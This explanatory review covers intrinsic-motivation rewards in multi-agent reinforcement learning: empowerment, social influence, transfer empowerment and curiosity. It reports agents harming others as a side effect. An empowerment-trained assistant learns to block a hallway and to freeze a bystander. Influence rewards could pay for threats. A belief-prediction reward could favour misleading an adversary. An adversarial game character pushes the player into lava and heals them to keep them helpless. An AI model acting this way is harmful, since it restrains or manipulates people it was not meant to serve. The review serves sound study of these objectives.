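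The same referee asked whether the bonus would discourage landing, since a lander close to the ground has few places left to go. Du and colleagues found that when they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Their successful copilot avoided this because it gave the bonus a small weight and also had a reward for landing, so the study doesn't show that empowerment alone is enough.

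Hovering is an example of a wider problem. Achieving a goal often means giving up options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holidays to choose from. An assistant that protected the family's options would obstruct that decision. The objective can therefore work against the person it is meant to help, even when nobody else is involved.

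### Simulated cooks and real programmers

Myers and colleagues wanted a version of the objective that would work in larger environments. They used effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves, and trained the assistant to maximise its discounted total over time:

𝓔 = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. To estimate the mutual information, the program learns to predict later states with and without knowing the person's latest action. If knowing the action makes the actual outcome much easier to predict, the action mattered, and the assistant earns more reward.

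They also proved a link between this quantity and the person's success:

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's average reward over a range of possible goals, β describes how reliably the person chooses good actions, and e is the mathematical constant. A high 𝓔 therefore guarantees that J is not too low. The theorem assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. Because J is an average, a person with a particular goal may still do badly. J also does not include other people's rewards.

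In Du and colleagues' grid world, the new method did about as well as theirs with two blocks. With more blocks, it did much better, while theirs did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the new method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. No real people took part in these experiments, and in *Overcooked* a program trained to imitate human players filled the person's role. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the person's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method.

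A year later, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. Such assistants often begin well and then write something the programmer did not want, so they trained theirs to complete whatever was predictable and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

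They cut off a finished program at a random point. A language model then estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of one) in the rest of the text. The training example is the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

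A predictable action carries little information about the future, so a programmer typing boilerplate has little effective empowerment. If the assistant types it, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choices matter. Predictability is only a rough substitute for empowerment, as Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. The probability estimate gives only an approximate upper limit on a single action's empowerment, and the training never measures what the programmer can do afterwards.

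Another language model, acting as the programmer, solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems with the new assistant, which was built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It solved 7% with the best comparison assistant built on the same model. Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would most enjoy using the new one. The participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it.

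The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person and the other about 333. By these figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and 21 from the other. The new assistant helped mainly by giving people fewer unwanted suggestions to read. They might also have welcomed a simpler assistant that just interrupted less often.

Ellis and colleagues note that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power, and argue that their method avoids this risk because it is about collaboration with people. But the only person in their experiments is the programmer, and the objective doesn't account for a colleague who later has to maintain the code. Myers and colleagues had already written that whom to empower is a key consideration. They pointed out that their method can single out one person, and that reversing a sign would make it minimise someone's empowerment,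 such as a political opponent's.

### A cost that the objective does not count

Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a bystander in settings such as homes and hospitals when the assistant serves only the user. A hospital robot may be there to help a nurse, but it also moves among patients and other staff. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots. In his experience, people will not use a device regularly unless it also makes life easier for the caregiver.

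They measure the harm as a difference between two assistants:

D_B = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

J_B is the bystander's empowerment over an episode with the assistant named in brackets. If D_B is positive, the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference assistant, which Yang and colleagues call disempowerment. A bystander can be disempowered in this sense without ending up with less empowerment than they started with.

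Suppose a box pins the user in a single cell, and the assistant can move it left or right. Either move lets the user reach four cells, so in a world without randomness, the user's empowerment rises from log₂ 1 = 0 bits to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Moving the box right blocks nobody, but moving it left cuts the number of cells the bystander can reach from four to two.

| Assistant's action | User's empowerment | Bystander's empowerment |
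|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Moves it right | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Moves it left | 2 bits | 1 bit |

An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment earns 2 bits either way, so its objective doesn't favour either side. The side it learns to choose may depend on accidents of training, such as which move it tried first. A designer could have the assistant break ties in the bystander's favour, which would remove this harm without reducing the user's empowerment.

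The problem would be harder if moving the box left gave the user a fifth cell, raising the user's empowerment to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The assistant would then have a reason to move the box left, because its reward includes the 0.32 bits the user gains but not the one bit the bystander loses. Breaking ties would not help here, so someone would have to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up.

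The measured disempowerment also depends on the reference assistant. Compared with an assistant that leaves the box alone, moving it left gives D_B = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and moving it right gives zero. An assistant that moves the box left or right at random would leave the bystander with 1.5 bits on average. Against that reference, moving left gives 0.5 bits of disempowerment, and moving right gives −0.5, which counts as a benefit even though it leaves the bystander's empowerment unchanged.

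Yang and colleagues call an action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. Their theorem gives a condition under which such actions add up to disempowerment overall:

ηδ_B > ε_out

Here η reflects how often the trained assistant makes local tradeoffs, δ_B is the least that the bystander loses from each one, and ε_out is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. If the losses are larger than any possible gains, the bystander ends up worse off.

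For example, suppose the assistant makes a tradeoff a quarter of the time and each one reduces the bystander's empowerment by 1 bit, so that ηδ_B = 0.25 bits. If the rest of its behaviour can benefit the bystander by at most 0.1 bits, the theorem guarantees disempowerment. If it can benefit the bystander by up to 0.3 bits, because the assistant also clears paths that both people use, the theorem is inconclusive.

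The theorem therefore depends mostly on the assumption that these offsetting gains have a small, known limit. To find that limit, a researcher has to know what the trained assistant does in the rest of the environment, and anyone who knew that could probably calculate D_B directly. The theorem clarifies how harm accumulates but does not predict how often training will produce it, so Yang and colleagues ran experiments to investigate that.

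### One hallway and a frozen bystander

The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers* (November 2025) introduced Disempower-Grid, a collection of grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some layouts they must touch a key first. If they have the same goal, both can occupy it at once, so neither has to lose for the other to win. They cannot move boxes or pass through each other. The assistant is not given their goals.

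The researchers trained the two simulated people alongside a randomly acting assistant, then fixed their behaviour. They then trained the assistant to increase either the user's empowerment or one of three simpler measures of the user's options, including Du and colleagues' substitute. The bystander lost empowerment under all four objectives in each of four hand-designed layouts.

The assistant's abilities differed between layouts. In one, it could push and pull the boxes next to it. It freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocked the hallway that the bystander needed. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its reward did not depend on the bystander's access to the hallway.

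In another setting, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, so it could not undo some of its moves. It helped the user less than before but harmed the bystander about as much, so making an assistant weaker does not necessarily make it safer for others. In a third setting, the assistant had no body and could move any box from a distance. It could not get in anyone's way itself, but where it put the boxes still restricted the bystander.

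In the last setup, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do this more often as training went on, and the user's empowerment rose at the same time. Nobody had rewarded the assistant for restraining anyone. The freeze probably made the user's actions more effective because a frozen bystander cannot step into the user's path. Here the assistant gained from harming the bystander, which it did not need to do in the hallway with the pushed box.

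To check that the result did not depend on where the goals were, Yang and colleagues generated 110 variants of the push-and-pull layout. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box across. The harm also appeared when the two people had different goals. But the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions were the same in all 110 variants, so the results show that the assistant harms the bystander in this particular hallway almost wherever the goals are, but they reveal little about how common such hallways are.

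The criterion for counting a variant was also easy to meet. The user's empowerment had to rise during training and the bystander's had to fall, but any fall was enough. The graphs for the hand-designed layouts are stronger evidence of harm, because the bystander there also earned less reward.

### Four hundred random layouts

The revised version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has a broader test that uses 400 randomly generated layouts on a five-by-five grid. It again gives the assistant four sets of abilities. The two people now follow a standard path-planning algorithm towards their goals.

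With the empowerment objective, the bystander lost empowerment in 43%, 56%, 31% and 27% of the random layouts under the four sets of abilities. Disempowerment was therefore common, but much less so than in the single hallway, where it occurred in 96% of variants (106 of 110).

Yang and colleagues also trained a "goal inference" assistant, which helps the user reach a specific goal. Its rates, in the same order, were 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%, worse than the empowerment assistant's in every case and by a wide margin in the last. In these experiments the goal-inference assistant is given the user's goal, so its harm to the bystander cannot come from guessing the goal wrongly.

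An assistant that knew the user's goal harmed bystanders more than the empowerment assistant did, so the harm more likely comes from counting only one person, which both objectives do, than from empowerment itself. Replacing empowerment with another objective that counts only the user may therefore not prevent it. The empowerment assistant may have done less harm because it tries to keep many cells open to the user, and some of those cells are also useful to the bystander. An assistant with a single goal has no reason to keep other routes clear. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

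In the revised version, an empowerment assistant also has less incentive to freeze the bystander. Freezing helps the user only if the bystander would otherwise get in the way, which is likely when the two have to share a narrow passage, as in the earlier layouts. In the random layouts, boxes confine the user, so moving a box brings a large gain and freezing a distant bystander brings almost none. The earlier result still shows what the objective can produce, but it now looks like a product of those layouts rather than a general tendency.

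### What the percentages measure

The layouts are only partly random. The program that generates them starts the user in a cell with few open neighbours and places boxes around it. It then starts the bystander in a cell from which they can reach their goal, and keeps the remaining boxes off their shortest path. The bystander therefore has much more empowerment to lose than the user, who starts with almost none. If the program had boxed in both people, the assistant might have freed both in some layouts. The percentages apply to situations in which a trapped user needs help near someone who doesn't, not to assistants in general.

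The reference assistant in these experiments acts at random, and some of its box moves will block the bystander by accident. An assistant that did nothing would be a stricter standard in layouts where the bystander starts out free. But a random assistant also sometimes clears a path that an idle one would leave blocked. Yang and colleagues' percentages could therefore be higher or lower with a different reference.

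The revised version also gives no threshold for how far the bystander's empowerment must fall in a single layout to count as harm. The program estimates empowerment from a limited number of random simulations, so if any fall counted, an assistant with no effect on the bystander would still appear to do harm in about half of the layouts by chance. Rates between 27% and 56% would then mean little, although 96% would still be far above chance. If only clear falls counted, even 27% would be substantial.

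The estimator itself differs from the formal definition, under which the bystander's empowerment depends on how everyone, including the trained assistant, actually behaves. The appendix describes a simpler calculation:

1. Start from the current positions of the people, the boxes and the assistant.
2. Have the bystander take one particular action while everyone else moves at random.
3. Let everyone, including the bystander and the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps, and record where the bystander ends up.
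4. Repeat this many times for each possible first action, and calculate how many bits the first action reveals about the final position.

The estimator counts only the first action as the bystander's choice, and the random moves that follow blur its effect. On open ground, a bystander can reach nine cells in two steps, so their potential empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The estimator gives only 1 bit, because the random second move often cancels or obscures the first. At longer horizons, the first action usually gives even less information about where the bystander ends up.

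As a result, the estimator responds most strongly to obstacles close to the bystander. A box in the next cell lowers the estimate even if the bystander can easily walk around it, but a box that seals the room's only exit may hardly change the estimate if the exit is far away.

Treating the assistant as random could also lead the estimate to understate the harm some assistants do. Suppose an assistant returns to a doorway whenever the bystander approaches. The estimate includes the assistant's current position but treats its later moves as random, so it leaves out the repeated blocking. Similarly, if an assistant keeps freezing the bystander, the estimate doesn't account for the next freeze.

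The estimator assumes that the bystander moves randomly in the same way with every assistant, so a fall in the estimate cannot come from the bystander settling into a routine, as a fall in effective empowerment can. The estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, which is closer to what most people would mean by having options. The first version describes an estimate of this kind as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it would be too high for a bystander who always walks north.

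Finally, the simulated people follow fixed rules towards their own goals, so they cannot ask the assistant to move a box, complain to the user or learn to stay out of its way. Real bystanders could do all of these things and might avoid some of the harm. They might also learn to give way to the assistant, and a measure based only on the positions of people and boxes would not capture what they lose by doing so.

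## What happens when agents are rewarded for influencing one another?

In most published experiments, agents that earned a reward for influencing one another worked together better. But the reward is the same for helpful and harmful influence. When researchers built game characters to reduce a player's options, the characters shot the player, pushed the player into lava and blocked the way back.

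### How the influence reward works

An assistant trained on a person's empowerment earns its reward for what that person can do. With a social influence reward, an agent earns it for changing what others actually do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward by asking how another agent would have responded if the first had acted differently. For an influencing agent A and another agent B, the calculation has four steps:

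1. Agent A acts, and the program works out how likely B is to take each of its possible actions in response.
2. The program swaps A's action for others that A could have taken, keeps everything else the same, and works out B's response to each.
3. It averages these responses, weighting each by how likely A was to take that action. The average describes how B would behave if it took no account of A.
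4. A's reward is the divergence between B's response to what A really did and this averaged response.

As a formula, with a and b for the two agents' actions, a' for the actions A could have taken and s for the situation:

c = D_KL[ p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(b | a', s) · p(a' | s) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If there are several other agents, A's influence reward is the sum of the divergences for each of them. A's total reward is a weighted sum of this influence reward and the task reward.

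Suppose A goes left or right with equal odds, and B goes the same way as A 90% of the time. Averaged over A's two actions, B goes left half the time. When A goes left, its reward is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

By symmetry, A earns the same reward for going right. If B ignored A when choosing its direction, B's actual and averaged responses would be identical, and A would earn nothing.

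Averaged over A's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so, like effective empowerment, it depends on how varied A's behaviour is. If A goes left 90% of the time, it earns only 0.04 bits for going left but 1.79 bits for going right, because B's response to a move right now differs far more from B's average behaviour. The average reward falls from 0.53 bits to 0.21, even though B responds to each of A's actions exactly as before.

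A's reward does not depend on why B follows it. A earns 0.53 bits whether B follows because A tends to find food or because A rams any agent that goes the other way.

### Apples, a river and a signal

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which each agent gains in the short term by acting selfishly, but all do better if they all cooperate. Five agents play, and each earns 1 point for every apple it collects. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it cleans. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly when few others are left nearby, so greedy harvesting destroys the supply. Agents can also fire a beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and any agent it hits loses 50.

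The researchers built three versions of the reward. In the basic version, the program reads the other agents' policies directly, and the agents that earn the reward can influence only those that don't compute it for themselves. In the second, agents send each other symbols, and the influence reward trains only the choice of symbol. In the third, each agent learns a model that predicts what the others will do and uses it to calculate its own influence reward.

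The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's, so agents must be able to see each other's rewards.

| Method | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
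| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward did better than ordinary learning in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. These results come from the best settings the researchers found, with five training runs each. The advantage over ordinary learning also held across the five best settings.

A high group reward can hide harm to one member. In some *Harvest* runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, which left more for the others and raised the total. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs. They also multiplied each total by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still scored higher. Checking equality mattered because even agents trained to maximise a combination of their own reward and everyone else's produced unequal results. In *Cleanup*, every solution they found that scored more than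 20 points left at least one agent with zero or negative reward.

One *Cleanup* run shows how influence can help. The researchers gave the influence reward to a single agent. The others wandered about while they waited for apples to grow, but this agent moved only when it was going after an apple. It gained influence because agents that couldn't see the apple patch could infer from its movements whether there was anything to collect, and change their plans accordingly.

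In the basic version's best *Cleanup* setting, the influenced agents also earned a reward for being influenced, so some of their responsiveness may have come from that reward and not from the usefulness of the signal. The other two versions did not use this reward.

In a separate test, one agent was trapped in a box and another could either let it out or collect apples, which never ran out. An ordinary agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. The freed agent had more ways to respond, and the agent that released it earned a burst of influence reward. But that agent gave up almost nothing by opening the box, so the test doesn't show what it would do if the two had to compete for apples.

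### When does influence help the one influenced?

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another uncooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on how heavily the designer weights influence against the task. They offer a reason to expect cooperation when the influence comes through messages. A listener can ignore any symbol, and in their design it learns how to act only from its own task reward. It will learn to respond to a speaker only if doing so helps it collect apples, so a speaker rewarded for influence has to send something useful.

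The results fit this account. Speakers had more than their average influence in less than a tenth of time steps, which suggests that listeners responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and training runs, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward for themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. These correlations don't establish that the messages caused the gain, because some settings may have produced better learners, which would both use messages more and collect more apples.

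The argument also depends on agents meeting repeatedly. A speaker that lies to the same listeners will lose its influence once they learn to ignore it, but Jaques and colleagues note that nothing guarantees honesty when agents meet only once. Even in repeated games, a listener has to be misled a few times before it learns to ignore the speaker.

The argument is much weaker for physical actions, because the other agent often can't ignore them. An agent that stands in a doorway changes the route of everyone who needs to get through. Going around is in their interest, but they would have been better off if the doorway had been clear. The same is true of threats. An agent that fired the fining beam at anyone who approached a patch of apples would strongly influence where the others went. They would be right to stay away, but the threat would leave them worse off.

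Jaques and colleagues report no case in which the reward produced manipulation or harm. But they didn't test a setting where harmful influence would earn more than helpful influence, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the reward is safe.

In the version with a model of other agents, an agent earns the reward only for influencing others it can see, because its predictions are more accurate for them than for agents out of view. The researchers point out that this could have the side effect of encouraging agents to stay close to each other, and defend it on the grounds that people also seek company. An assistant with this reward might be a nuisance to a bystander who would rather be left alone.

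### Predicting what others believe

An agent can also influence others by changing what they believe. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe their reward as one based on influencing others' beliefs, but the formula rewards an agent for predicting them:

r_int = −(average error in predicting the other agents' beliefs)

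An agent can raise this reward by predicting better, for instance by watching the others more closely. It can also raise it by influencing the others so that their beliefs become easier to predict.

The researchers tested the reward in a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents can sense how far they are from the target, and they score better when one of them is near it and their adversary is far from it. The adversary has to identify the target by watching them. All the agents in the comparison below had a component that estimates facts about the game, such as which landmark is the target. The only difference is which agents also earned the reward for predicting others' beliefs.

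| Who earned the belief reward | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the reward did better, and the other side did worse. Good agents with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks partway through, which could mislead an adversary that was watching them. An adversary with the reward moved more decisively towards a landmark. These are preliminary results from one simple game, averaged over five training runs. Deceiving the adversary was already part of the good agents' task, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward leads to deception when the task doesn't call for it.

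The formula gives some reason for concern, because an agent can earn the most when others are certain, whether or not they are right. For beliefs about discrete facts, such as which landmark is the target, Oguntola and colleagues measure the prediction error by cross-entropy. If the adversary thinks each landmark equally likely, even a perfect prediction of that belief leaves an error of 1 bit. If the adversary is certain, a perfect prediction has no error. In this game, a good agent would therefore serve both its task and its intrinsic reward by making the adversary confident about the wrong landmark.

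### Transfer empowerment

Social influence is a measure of how much one agent's behaviour actually changes another's. Transfer empowerment is a measure of how much it could. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, define it for agents k and j as

𝔈(k→j) = max over k's possible policies of I(k's action now; j's next action | s)

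Salge and Polani had earlier used what agent j senses instead of what it does. This matters because an agent can easily change what another agent sees, but it can change what the other does only if the other reacts.

In the example with left and right, transfer empowerment is 0.53 bits even if A nearly always goes left, because B would still follow if A went right. The main advantage over social influence is that an agent that has found the best way to do a task can keep doing it without losing the reward, as long as its partner would respond if it acted differently.

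Agents that train together often learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners and stop responding to what those partners do, so the team fails when a partner's behaviour changes. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted to correct this. In one test, a speaker that can't move sends symbols to a listener, which has to reach a landmark only the speaker can identify. The harder version has six obstacles that only the speaker can see, and six landmarks but only five symbols, so the speaker has to steer the listener rather than just name the landmark.

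| Training method | Easy version: target reached | Hard version: target reached | Hard version: obstacle hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard joint training | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

Transfer empowerment helped considerably when the listener had to follow directions, but made no real difference when the speaker could name the target. In another task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They succeeded in 89.9% of episodes with transfer empowerment and 80.5% with standard joint training. A related reward, for the group's combined control over what happens next, raised the success rate to 95.9% and cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. Simulated cars trained with this group reward also collided less often at junctions (5.6% compared with 12.7%), because they reacted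 earlier and gave way.

In a follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar speaker and listener. In the simple task, the listener's average distance from its target was 0.414 with transfer empowerment, nearly twice the 0.221 of standard training. In the hard task, the distance was 0.440 compared with 0.520 for standard training, and the rate of hitting obstacles fell from 60% to 27%. The learning curves average only three training runs, so small differences mean little, but the simple task suggests that this reward can make agents worse at tasks they would have learned without it.

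Van der Heiden and colleagues also fixed the speaker's symbol for several steps to see what the listener would do. After standard training, the symbols already corresponded fairly well to directions. After training with transfer empowerment, they report, the speaker had "nearly perfect control" over the listener and could make it stop with one symbol.

Such control is useful when the speaker knows the way and shares the listener's goal, as it did in these experiments. But the reward depends only on whether the listener responds, not on whether the response is good, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. The agents have to learn good responses from the task reward. A listener trained this way might follow a mistaken or hostile speaker just as closely. Neither paper tested this, and neither tested the agents with unfamiliar partners, although the aim was to make them less dependent on their training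 partners.

The two papers contain no example of manipulation by agents with the social influence reward either. The closest thing to harm is in the task with three landmarks, where these agents had a collision rate of 70.3%, compared with 50.0% for agents that learned separately without the reward. Collisions lowered the whole team's reward, so this looks more like poor coordination than an attempt to gain at another's expense. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the influence reward interfered with the best strategy for the task, as one would expect if it favours varied behaviour.

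### Companions and adversaries

A designer can combine an agent's own empowerment, another's empowerment and transfer empowerment in one objective. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, does this to create video game companions. These are non-player characters (NPCs), which the program controls. Most NPCs follow fixed scripts and behave foolishly when the game changes in a way their designers didn't foresee. The companion instead acts to raise the player's empowerment as well as its own. In CORDIS's *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, an EU summary of the research, Salge describes the companion's motivations as staying alive, helping the player and sustaining the player's empowerment.

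Two years later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, turned the companion into an adversary by making the weight on the player's empowerment negative. At each turn, the character chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 · (own empowerment) − 0.5 · (player's empowerment) + 0.1 · (transfer empowerment)

Transfer empowerment here is the character's potential influence on what the player senses. It has a small positive weight to keep the character close enough to affect the player later. All three quantities are calculated over the next three steps.

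Suppose a character can block a doorway or step aside. The table uses invented values in bits to compare the adversary's formula with one that weights the player's empowerment at +0.5.

| Action | Own | Player's | Transfer | Score with +0.5 | Score with −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the doorway | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Steps aside | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.55 | −0.45 |

Changing the weight from positive to negative is enough to make the character block the doorway instead of stepping aside.

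The researchers tested the adversary in a turn-based dungeon game in which the player had to reach a goal tile. They made actions more likely to fail as a character lost health, so that an injury would immediately reduce empowerment. The adversary had no instruction to attack and no information about the player's goal, and it assumed that the player chose among all possible actions at random.

The first experiment used an arena divided by a wall with a narrow gap at each end. With the standard weights and a ranged attack, the adversary stayed on its own side, where it had room to move, and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. The researchers then lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment to 0.1 (zero, according to a figure caption) and doubled the weight on the player's to −1. With these weights, the adversary went through the gap to chase and shoot the player.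 When the player also had a ranged attack, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

In the second experiment, the two characters faced each other on a platform surrounded by lava, which drains health. When the adversary could only move, it approached the player and got in the way. When the researchers let it push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just before death, leaving the player too little health to return to the platform. According to Guckelsberger and colleagues, control over a living player added to the adversary's own empowerment. When they gave that empowerment less weight, the adversary let the player die.

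The tactics changed with the adversary's abilities. An adversary that could fly escaped over the lava when the player attacked, then came back and shot from a distance. When there was a tile that restored health, an injured adversary took it, pushing the player off if necessary.

In the third experiment, on traps, the player walked down a corridor past three turrets while the adversary stood in another area beside the triggers that fired them. The adversary set off each turret as the player came into range and waited while the player was between turrets. As the player neared the goal and an open passage between the two areas, the adversary left the triggers and attacked directly. When the adversary had less health, it fired from where it was instead.

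The healing is the most informative result for judging harm. The adversary used its ability to heal the player to keep the player alive and helpless. Because healing normally counts as help, a researcher who measured only how long the player survived would have concluded that the adversary became kinder when it gained this ability. An agent can benefit from another's survival, and even make sacrifices to secure it, because it gains control over the survivor.

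The adversary in these experiments was designed to cause harm, because its objective included a term for another agent with a negative weight. The pendulum that held down a weaker neighbour had no term for its neighbour. The experiments show that a single negative weight can produce many forms of harm that nobody listed in advance, from blocking a path to setting off a trap at the right moment. They don't show that empowerment or influence rewards lead to hostile behaviour by accident.

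The evidence is also qualitative. The researchers controlled the player themselves, chose the situations that produced the most distinct behaviour, and described what they saw. They give no success rates or comparison with other kinds of adversary. Guckelsberger's thesis abstract, posted by the QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020), likewise describes the companion and adversary studies as qualitative and observational. The adversary also had a correct model of a small game, which it used to calculate the consequences of its actions exhaustively. A learning agent with the same objective would first have to discover these tactics.

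## What happens when a curious agent shares its environment with other agents?

A curious agent can waste much of its training on other agents whose behaviour it will never learn to predict. In teams, a reward for curiosity can also keep agents from learning the best way to do their task. Researchers have documented both problems in simulations, but their experiments hardly address whether a curious agent also harms the other agents.

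### Why the reward fades in one world and not in another

Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as the surprisal of whatever happens next:

r_int = −log₂ p(next state | current state, action)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model assigned to the next state before it occurred. The agent receives no reward for an outcome with a probability of 1, and 3 bits for one with a probability of 1/8. In practice, the program uses the squared prediction error, which serves the same purpose.

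The average reward has two parts:

average r_int = H(next state) + D_KL(true probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

The entropy H measures the randomness of the outcome, given the current state and action, and the divergence D_KL measures the model's remaining error. Learning reduces only the divergence. Suppose another robot turns left at a junction 75% of the time, and the curious agent's untrained model gives both directions equal odds. The agent receives an average reward of 1 bit per observation, of which 0.81 bits come from randomness and 0.19 from the model's error. Its average reward never falls below 0.81 bits, however long it watches, whereas the reward would fade to zero if the other robot always turned left.

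Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues explain in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023) that the agent may therefore get stuck repeating whatever has the highest entropy. Burda and colleagues add that the agent faces the same problem even in a world that isn't random if its model is too simple, if it learns poorly, or if it can't see everything that determines the outcome.

### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned +1 only for reaching it. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently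 with enough training.

One version of the agent used features meant to exclude anything its actions did not affect, which is how Pathak and colleagues had dealt with moving leaves. This didn't prevent the problem here because the agent itself changed the channel, and an agent that can produce randomness can reward itself without making progress.

### Curious Pong

In the same study, two curious agents played the video game *Pong* against each other and received no reward for scoring. Their rallies grew longer during training, until they lasted more steps than the game's emulator could handle. The background colours then began to change at random and the paddles stopped responding.

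The agents probably keep rallies going because scoring a point returns the ball to a familiar starting position, while continued play produces new situations. Burda and colleagues give a similar explanation for why curious agents avoid dying in other games, where death sends them back to a beginning they can already predict.

A single network controlled both paddles through separate outputs, so one learner was playing against itself, although the result looks like two rivals learning to cooperate. The researchers reported the length of play but no score, since a score would have been meaningless. The experiment shows that curiosity alone can produce skilled play without any attempt to win. It leaves open what two separate learners would do and whether curiosity would distract a player also rewarded for winning.

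### Why other agents are hard to predict

Another agent often acts on information that the observer lacks. A delivery robot may follow radio instructions perfectly when it turns left or right, but its turns look random to an agent that can't hear the radio.

Some agents also have good reason to be unpredictable. In the coin-matching game described earlier, each player's safest strategy is to show heads or tails with equal odds. A curious agent watching such a player would earn 1 bit per round indefinitely.

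Other agents change their behavior as they learn, so the part of a curious agent's reward that comes from ignorance can rise again after it has faded. A television's randomness stays the same, so a model can at least learn how random it is.

But another agent's behaviour, unlike random images on a television, is often worth learning, so a useful remedy has to remove the reward for randomness but keep the reward for understanding the other agent.

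### A curious observer among scripted agents

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) placed a curious observer in the middle of a simulated room. It could only stay still or turn on the spot, by one of four angles to either side. In each quarter of the room, one or two spheres behaved in a different way, and the observer could see at most one quarter at a time. Some spheres stayed still, moved back and forth, or wandered at random. Others behaved more like animals or people, approaching objects, chasing or imitating one another, or hiding when the observer looked at them.

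The "mixed" room had one still, one repetitive, one random and one lifelike behaviour. The "noisy" room had three random behaviours and one lifelike one. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight lifelike behaviours (four kinds, each in a regular and a more random form) and compared five rewards:

- **Prediction error** is the ordinary curiosity reward.
- **Disagreement** pays for observations on which three separately trained models make different predictions.
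- **Random network distillation** pays for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. It measures this by how badly one network reproduces the output of another whose random weights never change.
- **Learning progress, short memory**, pays for how much better the current model predicts than the model from one update earlier.
- **Learning progress, long memory**, is the researchers' own method. It replaces the earlier model with a slowly updated average of all past models.

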